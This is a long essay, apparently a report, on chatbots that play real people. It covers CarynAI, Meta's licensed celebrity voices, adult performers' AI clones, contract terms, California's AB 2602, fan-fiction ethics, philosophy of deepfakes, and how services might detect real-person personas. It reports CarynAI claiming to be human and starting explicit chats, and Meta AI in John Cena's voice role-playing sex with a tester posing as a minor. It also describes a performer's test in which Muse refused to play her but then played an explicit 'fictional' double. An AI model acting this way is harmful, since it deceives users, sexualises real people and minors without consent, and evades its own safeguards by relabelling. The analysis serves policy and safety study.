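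Marjorie and the company designed the bot to be "flirty and fun", according to PetaPixel's *Influencer Rents Out AI Version of Herself Which Immediately Goes Rogue* (2023). It was soon having explicit conversations with subscribers, which she said no one had programmed it to do. Sternlicht wasn't sure the team had really been surprised, since sex was an obvious attraction of a virtual girlfriend.

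Users pushed for sexual conversations, but the bot also started them. When a reporter asked about a skiing trip, the bot's answer ended in sex, according to BroBible's *The AI Clone Of A 24-Year-Old Snapchat Star Went Completely Rogue*. The bot also told the reporter, "I'm a human being who's in love with you". Marjorie could see a chat only if the user shared it, according to a Washington Post article reprinted by Jewish World Review. This protected subscribers' privacy, but it meant she could not check how often the bot did such things in her name.

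The service stopped working in October 2023, apparently soon after police arrested the head of Forever Voices over an alleged attempt to set fire to his apartment. In 404 Media's *Users Can't Speak to Viral AI Girlfriend CarynAI*, Marjorie said she had ended her relationship with the company. BanterAI, a startup offering "AI phone calls" with influencers, then bought the rights from her, but The Conversation reports that Forever Voices kept running its own version for some time.

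BanterAI tried to make its version more friendly than romantic, but users still became sexually aggressive. Marjorie said she was less disturbed by what they wrote than by the bot playing along. She shut it down in early 2024 because she felt she had lost control of it. She had also received death threats from people who called her "evil" for creating CarynAI, a risk that no contract with the company could have removed.

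### Meta's celebrity characters and voices

Meta paid to use celebrities' faces in 2023 but gave the characters invented names and personalities. The football player Tom Brady appeared as "Bru", a sports debater, according to Futurism. When Sternlicht (2023) tested several characters for Fortune that October, they often failed to acknowledge products that the stars endorsed, and some disparaged those products. So a celebrity could upset a sponsor through a chatbot that didn't use her name.

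Meta withdrew the characters in July 2024, the same week it released a tool for creators to make chatbots of themselves, according to The Verge's *Meta moves on from its celebrity lookalike AI chatbots*. None of the characters had attracted a particularly large following. But a persona could outlast the celebrity's involvement, as "Big sis Billie" did.

Meta also bought the right to use actors' voices for its general assistant, Meta AI. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) reports deals worth up to seven figures with Kristen Bell, Judi Dench and John Cena. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Meta had assured the actors it would keep their voices out of sexually explicit discussions. Fortune (2025) describes this as a restriction in their contracts.

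The Journal's reporters held hundreds of test conversations with Meta's bots over several months. Speaking as Cena, Meta AI engaged in a graphic sexual scenario with a tester who had identified herself as a 14-year-old girl. In another chat, it described police arresting Cena for statutory rape and his wrestling career ending. Cena had licensed his voice, but Meta AI was playing Cena himself committing a crime.

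The bots also used Bell's voice for romantic scenes as Princess Anna, her character in Disney's *Frozen*. Disney said it had never authorized such scenes and had demanded that Meta stop. An actor's license for her own voice doesn't give a company the right to use a character that a studio owns. Bell's spokesman declined to comment, and representatives of Cena and Dench did not respond.

Meta called the tests manipulative and the scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". It nonetheless blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with Meta AI and sharply limited explicit audio in the licensed voices. The reporters were looking for failures, so their tests don't show how often ordinary users had these chats. But if Meta promised to prevent such chats, it broke that promise even if they were rare.

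### The market in 2026

Adult performers now sell clones of themselves that are meant to be explicit. OhChat has offered such clones since October 2024 and asks creators for 30 pictures and a half-hour conversation with a bot. According to CNN, creators sign an agreement about how the clone behaves and how sexual it can be, keep 80% of the revenue, and can have the clone deleted at any time. The company had signed 20 creators when CNN reported on it. By 2026 it had about 250 creators and 400,000 users, according to WIRED figures summarized by LLMBase.

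In October 2026, the OnlyFans performer Lily Phillips launched an AI clone of herself that offers explicit chats, pictures, videos and live calls. IBTimes UK's *OnlyFans Star Lily Phillips Launches $9.99 AI Sex Twin* (2026) reports that she considers it an extension of herself rather than a replacement. If 1,000 people paid $9.99 a month and she kept 80%, the split CNN describes, she would receive about $8,000 a month.

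Creators choose very different limits. In Polyester's *OnlyFans Twins*, a performer called St James is happy for her clone to have sex on a balcony or skydive naked because her own body isn't at risk. Julian Shaw lets his clone appear shirtless but allows nothing more explicit.

Lana Rhoades's clone is a harder case of consent. Rhoades entered the adult industry in 2016 and left after eight months. She has since expressed regret about her films, and said in 2021 that she would probably have deleted them all if she had owned the rights. Her clone went on sale for $13.99 in November 2026 on Candy AI, a site for AI-generated pornography. IBTimes UK's *Ex-Adult Star Lana Rhoades Launches $13.99 AI Twin To Continue Career* (2026) reports that she wants to continue her career without filming explicit scenes.

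Bourbeau (2026), in *Le retour de Lana Rhoades*, notes that Rhoades's clone is modelled on her at 19, her age when she started, and will stay that age. He finds it strange that she has returned, even virtually, to an industry she considered toxic. But her choice isn't necessarily inconsistent, because she agreed to the clone and doesn't have to perform for it, whereas other people own the films she regrets.

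### What permission has to specify

A contract has to specify whether the company may use the person's voice, face, name, writing style or life story, and in what combination. Cena's case shows why a voice license needs to bar the chatbot from playing the speaker. The contract also has to account for the person's existing deals, since a clone might insult a sponsor or use a character the person doesn't own.

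The word "flirty" is too vague to limit sexual content. OhChat's four levels are clearer, but they describe only what the clone is supposed to do. The contract should say how the clone will respond when a subscriber pushes for more explicit content, who will test this, and what happens if the clone exceeds its limit. Someone who agrees to her clone having explicit chats with adults has not agreed to it having them with teenagers, so the contract should also set a minimum age for users and say how it will be checked.

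If the contract sets no end date, a woman's chatbot may still be playing a 25-year-old girlfriend when she is 50. The TikTok star Khaby Lame's proposed deal would give the company Rich Sparkle exclusive worldwide rights to a clone of him for 36 months. Macfarlanes warns that the company could damage his reputation by using the clone so widely that his followers come to see his appearances as inauthentic. A limit on how much the company may produce might prevent that, though an end date wouldn't.

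If she withdraws permission, the company needs to do more than hide the clone's page. It may also hold recordings, a cloned voice, a character definition and a model trained on her material, and the contract should specify which of these the company must delete. Pictures and messages that subscribers have already saved are harder to deal with. She may also want the right to suspend the clone immediately, since a month's notice would help little if the clone were having illegal conversations.

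The contract also has to cover what happens if the company is sold or collapses. Marjorie chose to take CarynAI to BanterAI, but Forever Voices still ran its own version. A useful clause would forbid transferring a clone without the creator's consent and require the old company to delete its copy. Otherwise, a creator who trusted one company could find her clone owned by another she would never have chosen.

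### California's AB 2602

California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, makes some vague digital replica clauses unenforceable. Proskauer notes that a clause fails only if three conditions all apply: it allows a replica of someone's voice or likeness to do work they would otherwise have done in person, it lacks a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses", and they had no qualifying representation.

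A lawyer counts as qualifying representation if they negotiated the replica rights and the commercial terms are clear and conspicuous in a signed document. A union also counts if its agreement expressly covers replicas, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A vague clause can therefore be enforceable if the person's lawyer negotiated it. Even without a lawyer, it can be enforceable if the uses fit the rest of the contract and the "fundamental character" of the original recording.

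That exception makes more sense for films than for chatbots. The Joint Policy Committee (2024) reports that the law follows language in the 2023 film and television contract of SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union. The Motion Picture Association, which represents studios, first opposed the bill because it feared interference with ordinary post-production, but became neutral after legislators amended the bill.

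The law may not cover many creators' clones. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 927* shows that it applies to agreements for "personal or professional services", and a company could say it is licensing an identity, not hiring anyone. The company could also argue that the clone doesn't replace work the creator would have done in person. For example, CarynAI's first-week revenue represents nearly 1,200 hours of conversation at $1 a minute, about seven times the number of hours in a week, and Rhoades's clone does what she no longer wants to do on camera.

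The law doesn't appear to cover text-only clones, because it applies only to a replica of someone's "voice or likeness". It also doesn't set a minimum age for users or give creators a right to withdraw, so a creator has to negotiate these herself.

### Do paying fans know that a machine answers?

Sites such as Candy AI and OhChat advertise their clones as AI, but the use of AI is less visible when software answers from a real creator's account. Digital Watch's *AI chatbots impersonate OnlyFans creators* reports that some management agencies use AI to exchange sexual messages with fans in a performer's name. Even if the performer has agreed to this, her fans have not.

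In *N.Z. v. Fenix*, filed in July 2024, subscribers sued OnlyFans over a similar practice by humans, alleging that agencies hired "chatters" to pose as creators and persuade fans to spend more. OnlyFans had advertised "authentic relationships" between creators and fans. On May 19, 2026, a federal court in California let part of the case continue, according to internetcases' *OnlyFans “chatter” fraud case survives in part* (2026). But Tushnet (2026), in *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat “chat scam” claims against OnlyFans*, reports that the claims against OnlyFans failed because of its contract terms, Section 230 and a lack of detail in the allegations.

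In another suit, two Illinois men said they would not have subscribed, or would have paid less, if they had known they weren't talking to the creators, according to Court Watch. Their complaint included no proof that agencies had written the messages. Their claims also don't show how most subscribers feel, because they are only two people and they want compensation. Some subscribers may not care who answers.

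Platform rules on AI don't always ensure that subscribers know who they are talking to. According to Sacra's *AI Commoditizes OnlyFans Creator Attention*, OnlyFans requires AI content to resemble the verified creator, but that doesn't tell a subscriber who wrote a message. Its rival Fansly bars AI systems from interacting with users without human oversight, but a fan could still think he was talking to the creator if an agency employee supervised the software.

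### Consent to sex work is not consent to simulation

A performer who makes an adult film agrees to certain acts, with certain people, for a fee, and she can stop during the scene. An AI clone of her can perform new acts with thousands of strangers, without her there to refuse. MIT Technology Review warns that unauthorized AI copies may do things performers never agreed to. Cole (2026) reports in *'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People* that when a performer tested Meta's Muse, its reply made this distinction: "work boundaries aren't personal consent".

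A singer who gives interviews accepts that people will discuss and criticize her, but she doesn't agree to act as anyone's girlfriend. The freedom to write fiction about public figures may justify some simulations of her even though she hasn't consented to them.

The right remedy depends partly on what the performer objects to. In DiResta, Klonick and colleagues' *Consent in the Age of AI* (2026), the researcher Elissa Redmiles says that some performers see simulation as theft, while others see it as a sexual harm too. Payment could compensate for lost income, but a share of the revenue would be a poor remedy for someone who never wanted to be in the scene.

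Performers who license clones of themselves argue that refusing would leave the money and the decisions to others. In *Cherie DeVille Talks AI Clones and Creator Ownership in WIRED Feature* (Anderson, 2026), DeVille says that if creators don't take part, AI companies will take most of the money in sex work. Jenna Jameson said she would work only with a platform that let creators control their clones. A clone can also earn money while its creator sleeps, and can continue after she stops performing.

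This is a good argument for giving performers control, but licensing a clone doesn't remove unauthorized copies. Riley Reid launched Clona.ai, which requires the consent of the people it imitates and charged $30 a month for her clone. By then, JanitorAI and Chub had already offered personas of her for some time, according to Gizmodo. Some performers may consent under pressure, licensing a clone mainly because they expect others to copy them anyway.

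Performers also have unequal bargaining power. A star like Jameson can choose a platform that accepts her conditions, while a newcomer may have to accept a studio's AI clause to get the job. The Daily Beast's *How Porn Stars Are Fighting Back Against AI* reports that sixteen performers said they had found clauses in their contracts letting studios use their likenesses in AI-generated content. Lustery, a site for videos by real couples, has promised in its contracts not to do this without consent, according to 404 Media's *Homemade Porn Site Promises Not to Train AI on Performers*.

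## Where does harmless fan role-play end?

People wrote fiction about living celebrities long before chatbots could play them. In the 17th century, the French novelist Madeleine de Scudéry put public figures into her books under invented names. The young Charlotte and Branwell Brontë wrote stories about the Duke of Wellington and his sons, who were alive at the time. Today's real-person fiction is mostly about actors, musicians, athletes and YouTubers. Fans build the characters from interviews, documentaries and music videos, and often pair two celebrities romantically.

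If these stories are harmless, a chatbot that plays a singer for one fan might seem harmless too. Most people would probably object to a bot that deceives someone, sends strangers to a woman's door or sexualizes a real child. They disagree much more about a bot that plays a real adult in sexual role-play only the user sees.

### The rules fans made for themselves

The largest fan fiction sites differ on whether to allow stories about real people. FanFiction.Net stopped accepting them in 2002. Archive of Our Own (AO3), a non-profit site run by volunteers, accepts them. AO3's *Terms of Service FAQ* explains that fans founded the site partly because commercial sites had often welcomed fan works while the sites were growing and then banned some of them.

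AO3 is very permissive about what happens in a story. Fiction about real people may be sexually explicit or unflattering, and may depict minors or people who are not well known (AO3, 2025). Unlike on JanitorAI, it makes no difference whether the person is famous. AO3 checks only whether stories are legal in the US and follow its other rules, and doesn't claim that all the stories it allows are morally fine. Over 15% of the complaints it receives each year are about works that offend someone but break no rule.

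AO3 is stricter about how a story affects the real person it depicts. Its *Content Policy* forbids revealing someone's private information, such as a home address. It also forbids impersonation, except in fiction that the author has clearly marked as fiction. Writing about a real person is never harassment in itself, but it may become harassment if the author posts a story in which that person is harmed and makes sure they see it, for example by "gifting" it to them on the site. AO3 also bans commercial promotion, so it has no equivalent of a paid bot.

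Fans also have their own customs. In *Reading out of context*, Popova describes writers adding disclaimers that a story is invented, and using a popular note to ask anyone who found the story by googling their own name to "hit the back button now". Many writers say they keep the character separate in their minds from the private person.

These customs can't be the whole reason fan fiction seems harmless, because Popova found people who make sexual deepfakes doing much the same. On two sites, some creators put the word "fake" in a watermark or used titles such as "Not Emma Watson". They labelled videos more carefully on a public hosting site than on their own forum. Popova leaves open whether the celebrities might still reasonably feel violated.

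Fans don't necessarily regard a sexual deepfake of a star as just another fan work. *This is a deepfake* (Li and Pang, 2025) describes an outcry among fans of Praew, a star of Thai television romances between women, over a sexual video that appeared to show her. These fans clearly didn't see the video that way, but one incident can't show what most fans think.

### When the story answers back

A reader of fan fiction might watch a singer fall in love with a stagehand, while a chatbot user can play the stagehand and have the singer tell him that she loves him. Fans have long improvised live scenes together on LiveJournal and Discord, but they needed a human partner, who could get bored, refuse a scene or say that it had gone too far. A chatbot is available at any hour and usually continues the scene.

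*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) identifies three things that make a chatbot feel like a partner in a relationship: it responds to what the user has just said, remembers earlier conversations, and seems to be a particular someone. A story can also offer a vivid character, but it can't reply to the reader or remember earlier conversations with them.

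One study of 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots found that some posters felt guilt, obligation or grief over a chatbot although they knew it was artificial. A language model had classified the posts as probably written by teenagers. The researchers had searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so the study can't show how common these feelings are. It also covers chatbots in general, not just those that play real people.

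For the depicted person, the main change from fan fiction to a chatbot is that the lines appear under their name, with no visible author. A story about a singer on AO3 normally shows its writer's username, often with notes and readers' comments, and nobody thinks the singer wrote her own dialogue. A chat also has no other fans present to object if the user goes further than their community would accept.

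But in one respect private role-play follows fan customs better than fan fiction does, because the singer will never find it by searching for her name.

### What people want from romantic role-play

Kieserman and colleagues studied users' motives in 2,078 Reddit posts about Character.AI. Some users wanted to be loved or looked after in a way they had never experienced. Others explored sexual interests, talked to a parent-like character, or practised for situations that had set off a mental health episode. Some had begun to worry that no real partner could compare.

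The popular characters the researchers examined often resembled those in romance novels. Of 1,468 descriptions, 26% involved unequal power (such as a boss and an assistant), 22% violence or abuse, and 18% an obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment. Of the descriptions that specified a gender, 87% included at least one man.

Many users therefore seem to want a familiar kind of story more than a particular person. Someone who chats with "CEO Jungkook" may mainly want the demanding boss and find the K-pop star convenient for the role. But this is a guess, because the researchers did not study users of celebrity bots separately. It also doesn't explain the ex-partner bot well, since a man who loads four years of messages into a chatbot evidently wants that particular woman.

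### The pervert's dilemma

Philosophers have discussed secret sexual depictions mainly when writing about deepfake pornography. Carl Öhman started much of this debate with his "pervert's dilemma". *Deepfakes at face value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) retells the case behind it, in which someone posts ordinary videos of themselves online and another person uses them to make a pornographic deepfake. The technology guarantees that the person depicted will never find out and that nobody but the maker can ever see it.

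Öhman believes that most people would still call this wrong, though he admits he has no data to prove it. Yet most people accept private sexual fantasies, and those don't have the other person's consent either. The dilemma is that three claims each seem true, but they can't all be:

1. Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without their consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent is normally not wrong.
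3. If the deepfake is certain to stay secret, there is no morally relevant difference between the two.

Neither effort nor the risk of a leak explains the moral difference between a deepfake and a daydream in Öhman's example. A deepfake may take more effort, but nobody thinks a daydream becomes wrong because it is elaborate. Öhman also assumes that the video can't leak. Actual files and chat logs can, so real cases always involve some risk that his example leaves out.

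#### Öhman's answer, and what it leaves out

Öhman's solution is to accept the third claim about a single deepfake but reject it about the practice as a whole. He argues that a secret deepfake, considered on its own, is no worse than a fantasy. But men make most deepfake pornography, for other men, about women who have not agreed to it. He thinks the practice helps to reduce women to sexual objects, even if no single video does. In his view, sexual fantasy in general does not have this role, although some fantasies may be objectionable for their content.

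In *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, Benn (2025) points out that an argument like this explains a harm to women as a group but not the complaint of the woman in the video. Kirkpatrick imagines a victim who is a rich, white, heterosexual man. If the deepfake wrongs him too, the oppression of women can't be the full explanation. In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, Rini and Cohen (2022) come closer to the individual's complaint by describing such deepfakes as "virtual domination", which Kirkpatrick explains as sexual objectification aimed at specific women.

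Öhman's solution is also awkward to apply to chatbots. Most of the popular characters on Character.AI are men, so a romantic bot of a male K-pop star may not belong to the practice he condemns. He could condemn the ex-girlfriend bot but have little to say about the K-pop star bot, even though neither person agreed to be portrayed.

#### Control over one's image

Other philosophers begin with the depicted person's control over how she appears to others. Adrienne de Ruiter argues that people have a right to decide how others represent them digitally, and that deepfakes violate that right by presenting them in ways that go against their will and their sense of who they are. Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins argue that people have a right not to have their social identity tampered with, because they need some control over their relationships. Catherine Kerner and Mathias Risse consider how deepfakes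 affect people both as people who know things and as people others know about.

These accounts work best when a depiction has an audience. A fake that changes what a woman's colleagues believe about her has obviously interfered with her social identity, but this is harder to say of one that only its maker has seen. Story and Jenkins therefore doubt that private deepfake pornography is inherently wrong, though they find it worrying.

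#### Consent and authority

Benn and Kirkpatrick both think that making a sexual deepfake can be wrong even if nobody else sees it. Benn starts with ordinary pornography. Agreeing to have sex is not agreeing to be filmed, so a sexual image needs its own consent. Benn then argues that an image can be "of" a person because it looks like her or because it was made from a photograph of her, and a deepfake usually meets both conditions. Adding sexual content to an innocent photo therefore requires her consent. The events in the new image never happened, but Benn writes that "fictions can wrong real people."

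Kirkpatrick compares the secret deepfake to a trespass that does no damage, or to a forged check. Suppose A owes B £50, and B forges A's signature on a check for that amount. B gets only what he is owed, but he still wrongs A by making a decision that belonged to A. Kirkpatrick argues that the maker of a deepfake likewise takes over a person's authority to decide what her face and voice do. A disclaimer doesn't help, because admitting to a forgery doesn't make it acceptable.

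Kirkpatrick distinguishes depiction from simulation to avoid banning too much. A painter or cartoonist interprets someone through the artist's own skill, while deepfake software uses a person's physical features as material for a performance that person never gave. Kirkpatrick also accepts showing a hairdresser a stranger's photo and fantasizing over a yearbook picture, since the fantasy creates no new object.

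Kirkpatrick concedes that readers who see a private deepfake as just a more advanced fantasy may not be persuaded, and calls this an "intuition stalemate". The trespass comparison is convincing only to someone who already thinks a person's likeness is like her house in the relevant way.

### Do these arguments apply to text?

Benn and Kirkpatrick write mostly about faces and voices, which a text persona of the singer doesn't have. Öhman's argument could still apply if sexual text bots became a practice that degraded women in the same way.

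Benn's argument applies only in part, because the singer's name identifies her but no photograph links her to the text. Benn doesn't settle whether intending to depict someone is enough to wrong them without a photograph. If it is, many explicit stories on AO3 also wrong their subjects. Some people would accept that conclusion, but most fan writers would not.

The bot built from an ex-girlfriend's messages is closer to a deepfake than the one that imitates a singer from her name and general reputation. The ex-girlfriend wrote those messages, so the bot preserves a trace of her, much as a photograph does. If Benn's reasoning about altered photos is extended to altered messages, she has a stronger complaint than the singer.

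Kirkpatrick's argument is about biometric data, and an imitation of someone's writing doesn't obviously use any. "I missed you today" resembles the forged check because it attributes to the singer words she did not choose. But a fan could type the same line himself in a story, and Kirkpatrick would presumably treat that as depiction. It would be odd if such a harmless line became a wrong because a model generated it. The distinction makes more sense for a whole persona, which keeps producing new words in her name, than for any one line.

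Story and Jenkins argue that a depiction is more worrying when it is harder for the viewer to doubt. Text is generally easier to doubt than video, so a text persona should worry them less. They also discuss a *Star Trek* character who makes lifelike, interactive simulations of his colleagues, and argue that sharing such simulations would be worse than sharing a deepfake. A chatbot with a colleague's cloned voice and real memories is still far from such a simulation, but it is closer to one than a short story is.

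### What people say they find acceptable

The available surveys show which judgments are common, though they can't settle the philosophical argument. In *Deepfake Privacy* (2021), Matthew Kugler and Carly Pace surveyed a representative sample of US adults about deepfake videos. Participants considered pornographic deepfakes made without consent extremely harmful. Labeling these videos as fictional did not make them seem less wrong, although a label made a substantial difference for other deepfakes.

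In *Violation of my body* (2024), Brigham and colleagues asked 315 people in the US about imaginary deepfakes of themselves. Respondents strongly opposed anyone making one without their consent and opposed sharing it even more, especially if it was sexual. Some were more tolerant of people who only sought out such material. Answers also depended on how the respondent knew the person who made the deepfake.

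Both surveys were about realistic fakes, and people may well judge text less harshly. An interview study, *Speculating on Risks of AI Clones to Selfhood and Relationships* (2023), came closer to chatbots. Lee, Ma and colleagues showed 20 people eight invented scenarios about interactive copies of living people. Participants were disturbed that others could misuse such a copy or use it to take someone's place. They also worried that a user who knew the person might become too attached to the copy, or that it would misrepresent the person. Twenty interviews can't show how common these concerns are.

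Researchers could fill this gap fairly cheaply by asking a large sample about the same private, sexual role-play in text, voice and video, with a celebrity in some versions and an ex in others.

### Which differences matter?

Deception is enough to make a persona wrong, but a persona can also do harm without deceiving anyone. Mahr (2026) notes in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power* that a growing body of research finds the main harm of deepfake pornography in making and spreading it without consent, not in fooling viewers. The participants who were unmoved by a "fictional" label seem to have felt the same way.

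**Publication** makes almost every problem worse. AO3's rule about gifting is also relevant, because sending a singer one story about her may do her more harm than showing it to a thousand fans. A user who emails her his chat logs is no longer keeping the fantasy private, even if he never posts them.

**Sexual content** matters a lot to most people, though it is hard to say where it begins. A persona can also wrong someone without any sexual content, as when a bot attributed offensive views to Joe Rogan.

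**Realism** matters mainly because it makes a persona easier to believe and harder to forget. In text, it comes less from polished writing than from true details. A clumsy imitation of an ex that uses her old nickname for her boyfriend may be more disturbing than a fluent imitation of a singer that draws only on album titles.

Fame justifies a lot of commentary, fiction and mockery, since public figures influence other people's lives and have chosen, or at least accepted, some public attention. It is a much weaker reason for sexual role-play. A singer's fame makes it likely that people will fantasize about her, but that doesn't mean she should have to put up with everything they make.

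**A personal tie** between the user and the person depicted often matters more than whether she is famous. A colleague has to keep working with the user, and an ex may have told him things she told nobody else, whereas a famous singer will probably never meet him. JanitorAI's rule against bots of private people protects the colleague and the ex, but it also covers strangers.

The **age** of the person portrayed comes closest to settling a case by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid sexual content about minors even in fiction, and few people would defend sexual role-play as a real child by saying it was private. AO3 allows such content in written stories but bans illustrating them with photographic or photorealistic images of people. A site that hosts other people's writing may see its role differently from a company whose model does the writing.

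**Effects on the user's conduct** could matter most and are the least understood. James Florence's case can't show whether private role-play makes a man more or less likely to bother the real woman. Until a study follows users over time, the risk better justifies looking for warning signs in particular conversations, such as questions about the woman's address, than condemning every private chat.

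### The case for leaving private fiction alone

Writers have long used real people in fiction without asking them, sometimes unkindly. FIRE, the US free speech group, defends fan fiction as "as old as storytelling itself" and mentions that some people describe Dante's *Inferno* as fan fiction of the Bible. In it, Dante put Branca Doria, a Genoese nobleman who was still alive, in hell. If fiction required its subject's consent, Doria could have blocked that portrayal.

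Privacy strengthens this argument. People write unsent letters to their exes, imagine arguments with their bosses and write unfair things about their families in diaries. Most of us would be embarrassed if the people concerned found out, but we don't think they have a right to stop us. To prevent similar role-play with a chatbot, a company has to examine what users write when they believe they are alone. This could expose the depicted person's secrets as well as the user's.

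A broad ban would also stop some valuable role-play. Kieserman and colleagues quote a user who calls these conversations an important part of recovery, because a chatbot lets them revisit distressing situations without anyone getting hurt. A woman preparing to confront her abusive father needs the chatbot to play him realistically, and it would be perverse to require his consent.

In Britain, politicians have argued about whether free expression should protect the making of sexual deepfakes. New Statesman (2025) reports that the government, under pressure from campaigners, stopped insisting on proof of the maker's intent, and its writer scorns the idea that faking pornographic images of women is a free speech issue. That dismissal is persuasive for realistic images but would be too hasty for text, because a law against writing a sexual scene about a real person and keeping it private would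 reach novelists, diarists and teenagers with crushes.

The free expression argument is strongest against governments and weaker against a company that declines to write the scene, because the user can still write it himself, as fans have always done. But if most people come to do their private writing with three or four companies' models, a refusal by all of them will feel a lot like a ban.

### Sorting the five cases

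| Case | Most plausible verdict | How widely shared |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | Wrong | Very widely |
| Labelled parody | Acceptable | Widely, unless it becomes explicit |
| Licensed clone | Acceptable within the creator's limits | Widely as regards the creator; disputed as regards lonely subscribers |
| Private romance | Acceptable if not explicit; uncertain if it is | Disputed |
| Ex-partner bot | Wrong if it turns her messages into sexual role-play; doubtful otherwise | Disputed, but with more against it than the private romance |

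Almost no one defends the false-identity bot. It deceives its users, it is public, and the singer has not agreed to it. Fan writers would object too, because it breaks their most basic custom, admitting that the story is made up.

The parody is nearly as easy to judge. It is openly fiction about a politician's public conduct, and his dislike of it is no reason to remove it. Clumsy flirting with voters is part of the joke. An explicit version would be harder to defend, because labels seem to reassure people much less when a fake is sexual. The satirist should put the word "parody" in the replies, because users share them without the bot's name.

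A creator who has freely agreed to a clone can't reasonably complain about what she agreed to. People disagree more about her subscribers. Some think an adult who has read a clear notice can spend his money as he likes. Others think it is wrong to sell affection to someone who is obviously coming to depend on it, no matter whom the bot imitates.

The non-explicit private romance is very close to a fan story that its author never publishes. Anyone who condemns it has to explain why the story is acceptable, and having a model supply the words seems too small a difference. Once the romance becomes explicit, Öhman's puzzle applies again. A reader who accepts Benn's or Kirkpatrick's view of images might extend it to text and say that the singer must consent. Someone who sees the chat as an assisted daydream will disagree, and no experiment could settle the disagreement. The arguments against the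 explicit chat are still weaker than those against a deepfake, because the chat uses neither her face nor her voice.

The ex-partner bot is worse than the private romance because the man knows the woman, could contact her, and is using words she wrote in confidence. If he asks the bot to write new sexual messages in her style, he is using her trust for a purpose she would very likely have refused. Even a defender of private fantasy could object to that, since he is no longer just remembering her messages but giving them to a company to produce new ones.

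The role-play would be much easier to accept if he gave the chatbot no messages, described her in a few sentences and practised saying goodbye, because that is little more than rehearsing in front of a mirror.

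## How can a model hold the line when the user writes the persona?

Fans had told Vanniall, an adult performer based in New York, that they "practiced" talking to her with chatbots. In the fall of 2026 she tried it herself with Muse, Meta's personal AI agent. Cole reports that Vanniall posed as a fan who wanted to rehearse meeting her at a convention, and that Muse agreed to play her in a friendly conversation. When she asked for a version of Vanniall that never said no, Muse refused because Vanniall was a real person. It also refused to infer from her professional work what she would consent to in private. But it agreed to play a "fictional" woman who was otherwise just like her, and the role-play became sexually explicit.

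Muse went along with every advance. One scene resembled a recent incident in which a drunk fan at a convention ignored Vanniall's refusals and held on to her until she mentioned calling security. This was one performer's test, so it can't show how often Muse behaves this way, but it does show that the safeguard failed when the label changed, even though Muse had given good reasons for protecting the real woman.

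People can be identified by more than their names. At the start of the chat, Muse had summarized Vanniall's public life, including her complaints about Muse and about deepfakes of her. Anyone who read the whole conversation would have known who the "fictional" woman was. JanitorAI's rule against thinly disguised bots suits this problem better, but a person or software still has to notice who the character is.

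### Six questions about a persona

Ideally, a model would have the answers to six questions before it plays someone in an intimate scene. It can get some answers from the chat, but for others it depends on the service, meaning the company that runs the assistant or hosting site.

| Question | What the model can learn from the chat | What only the service can know |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a real living person? | Names, jobs, shared history, pasted messages, what the user says about her | Whether an uploaded photo or another bot points to the same person |
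| Is she famous? | Whether she appears in its training data | Whether she has become famous since |
| Is she an adult? | A famous person's age; clues such as a school | The user's own age, if the service has checked it |
| Is the scene intimate? | Nearly everything | What happened in deleted chats or separate image tools |
| Is anyone likely to be deceived? | Sincere questions, travel plans, offers of money | Who wrote the character definition, and what notice is on the screen |
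| Has she given permission? | Only what the user claims | Whether a contract exists, and what it allows |

The first question is easier to answer for private people than it looks. A model can't check whether "Anna from work" exists, but it usually doesn't need to. If the user says she sits opposite him and he has liked her since March, the model can treat her as real without knowing which Anna she is. Four years of dated messages are even stronger evidence. A user can lie about whether she is real, but many won't think to.

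A site could have a language model read the character definition of each published bot. *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory* (2025) describes a similar prompt, used to build a test for role-playing models, that sorts characters into "Real-Life Role" and "Fictional Role". The prompt defines real people as those who exist or have existed and whose lives are verifiable. A hosting site would have to change that definition because it groups the dead with the living and doesn't clearly cover private people, such as a colleague nobody has written about.

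If a service has the same rule on sexual scenes for everyone, it matters less when the model misjudges whether someone is famous. A model that doesn't recognize a newly elected politician might wrongly refuse to mock him, but the user can correct it by explaining who he is.

Sometimes a persona's age becomes clear only when the user's description is combined with their account data. If an account belongs to a 15-year-old and the persona is "a girl in my class", the girl is almost certainly a minor too. The description doesn't include the user's age, so the service has to pass it to the model.

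The service could also help the model avoid deceiving users by adding a line that says who wrote the character definition. A user who wrote the singer's persona knows where it came from, but a stranger who found the bot through a search may not. Without that line, the two conversations can look identical to the model.

Permission is the hardest to establish. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026), a study of how well models play characters, warns that adapting such work to real individuals would require explicit consent and stronger protections. The model cannot ask the person depicted, so it can safely rely on permission only if the service has a record of it.

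A service would probably look first at what the role-play involves. If a user asks a chatbot playing a singer to explain how she writes songs, nobody needs to establish whether she has licensed a clone. The difficult questions about identity and permission become urgent only if the conversation turns sexual or deceptive, and most may never do so.

### Checks before the conversation starts

A service can check a published bot's character definition once, before thousands of people use it. Because the check is done only once, it can be slow and careful, with a person reviewing doubtful cases. The check works less well when the definition is only a name and a greeting, and there is no published definition to check when a user sets up the persona in a private chat.

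Names and pictures provide further clues. Brigham, Qin and Kohno identified 489 companion apps and examined 30 of them in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (2026). Fourteen let users base a companion's appearance on a photo, and five of those also let users control the companion's body or clothing, or make explicit images. Another six apps let users describe a real person's looks in text or choose matching features. Three apps let users copy a voice from a recording.

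The researchers describe an automatic warning about real people's photos in only one app, Character.AI. It flagged a picture while they were making a video and offered to restyle it. This was a false alarm, because the picture was an AI-generated image of an invented companion. Software that looks for realistic faces can't determine by itself whether a face belongs to a real person. Matching the picture against photos of celebrities would help with the singer, but a site has no such collection for ex-partners, and building one would create a serious privacy problem.

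Some companies have little commercial interest in looking for personas based on real people. According to Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare*, Linky AI advertised digital girlfriends resembling "a friend, colleague, or ex". Brigham and her colleagues found almost 150 ads on Meta's platforms for avatars that could look like "someone you know" or "someone you shouldn't". A company that advertises this expects its users to copy real people, so detecting them is hardly the problem.

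### What happens in a long conversation

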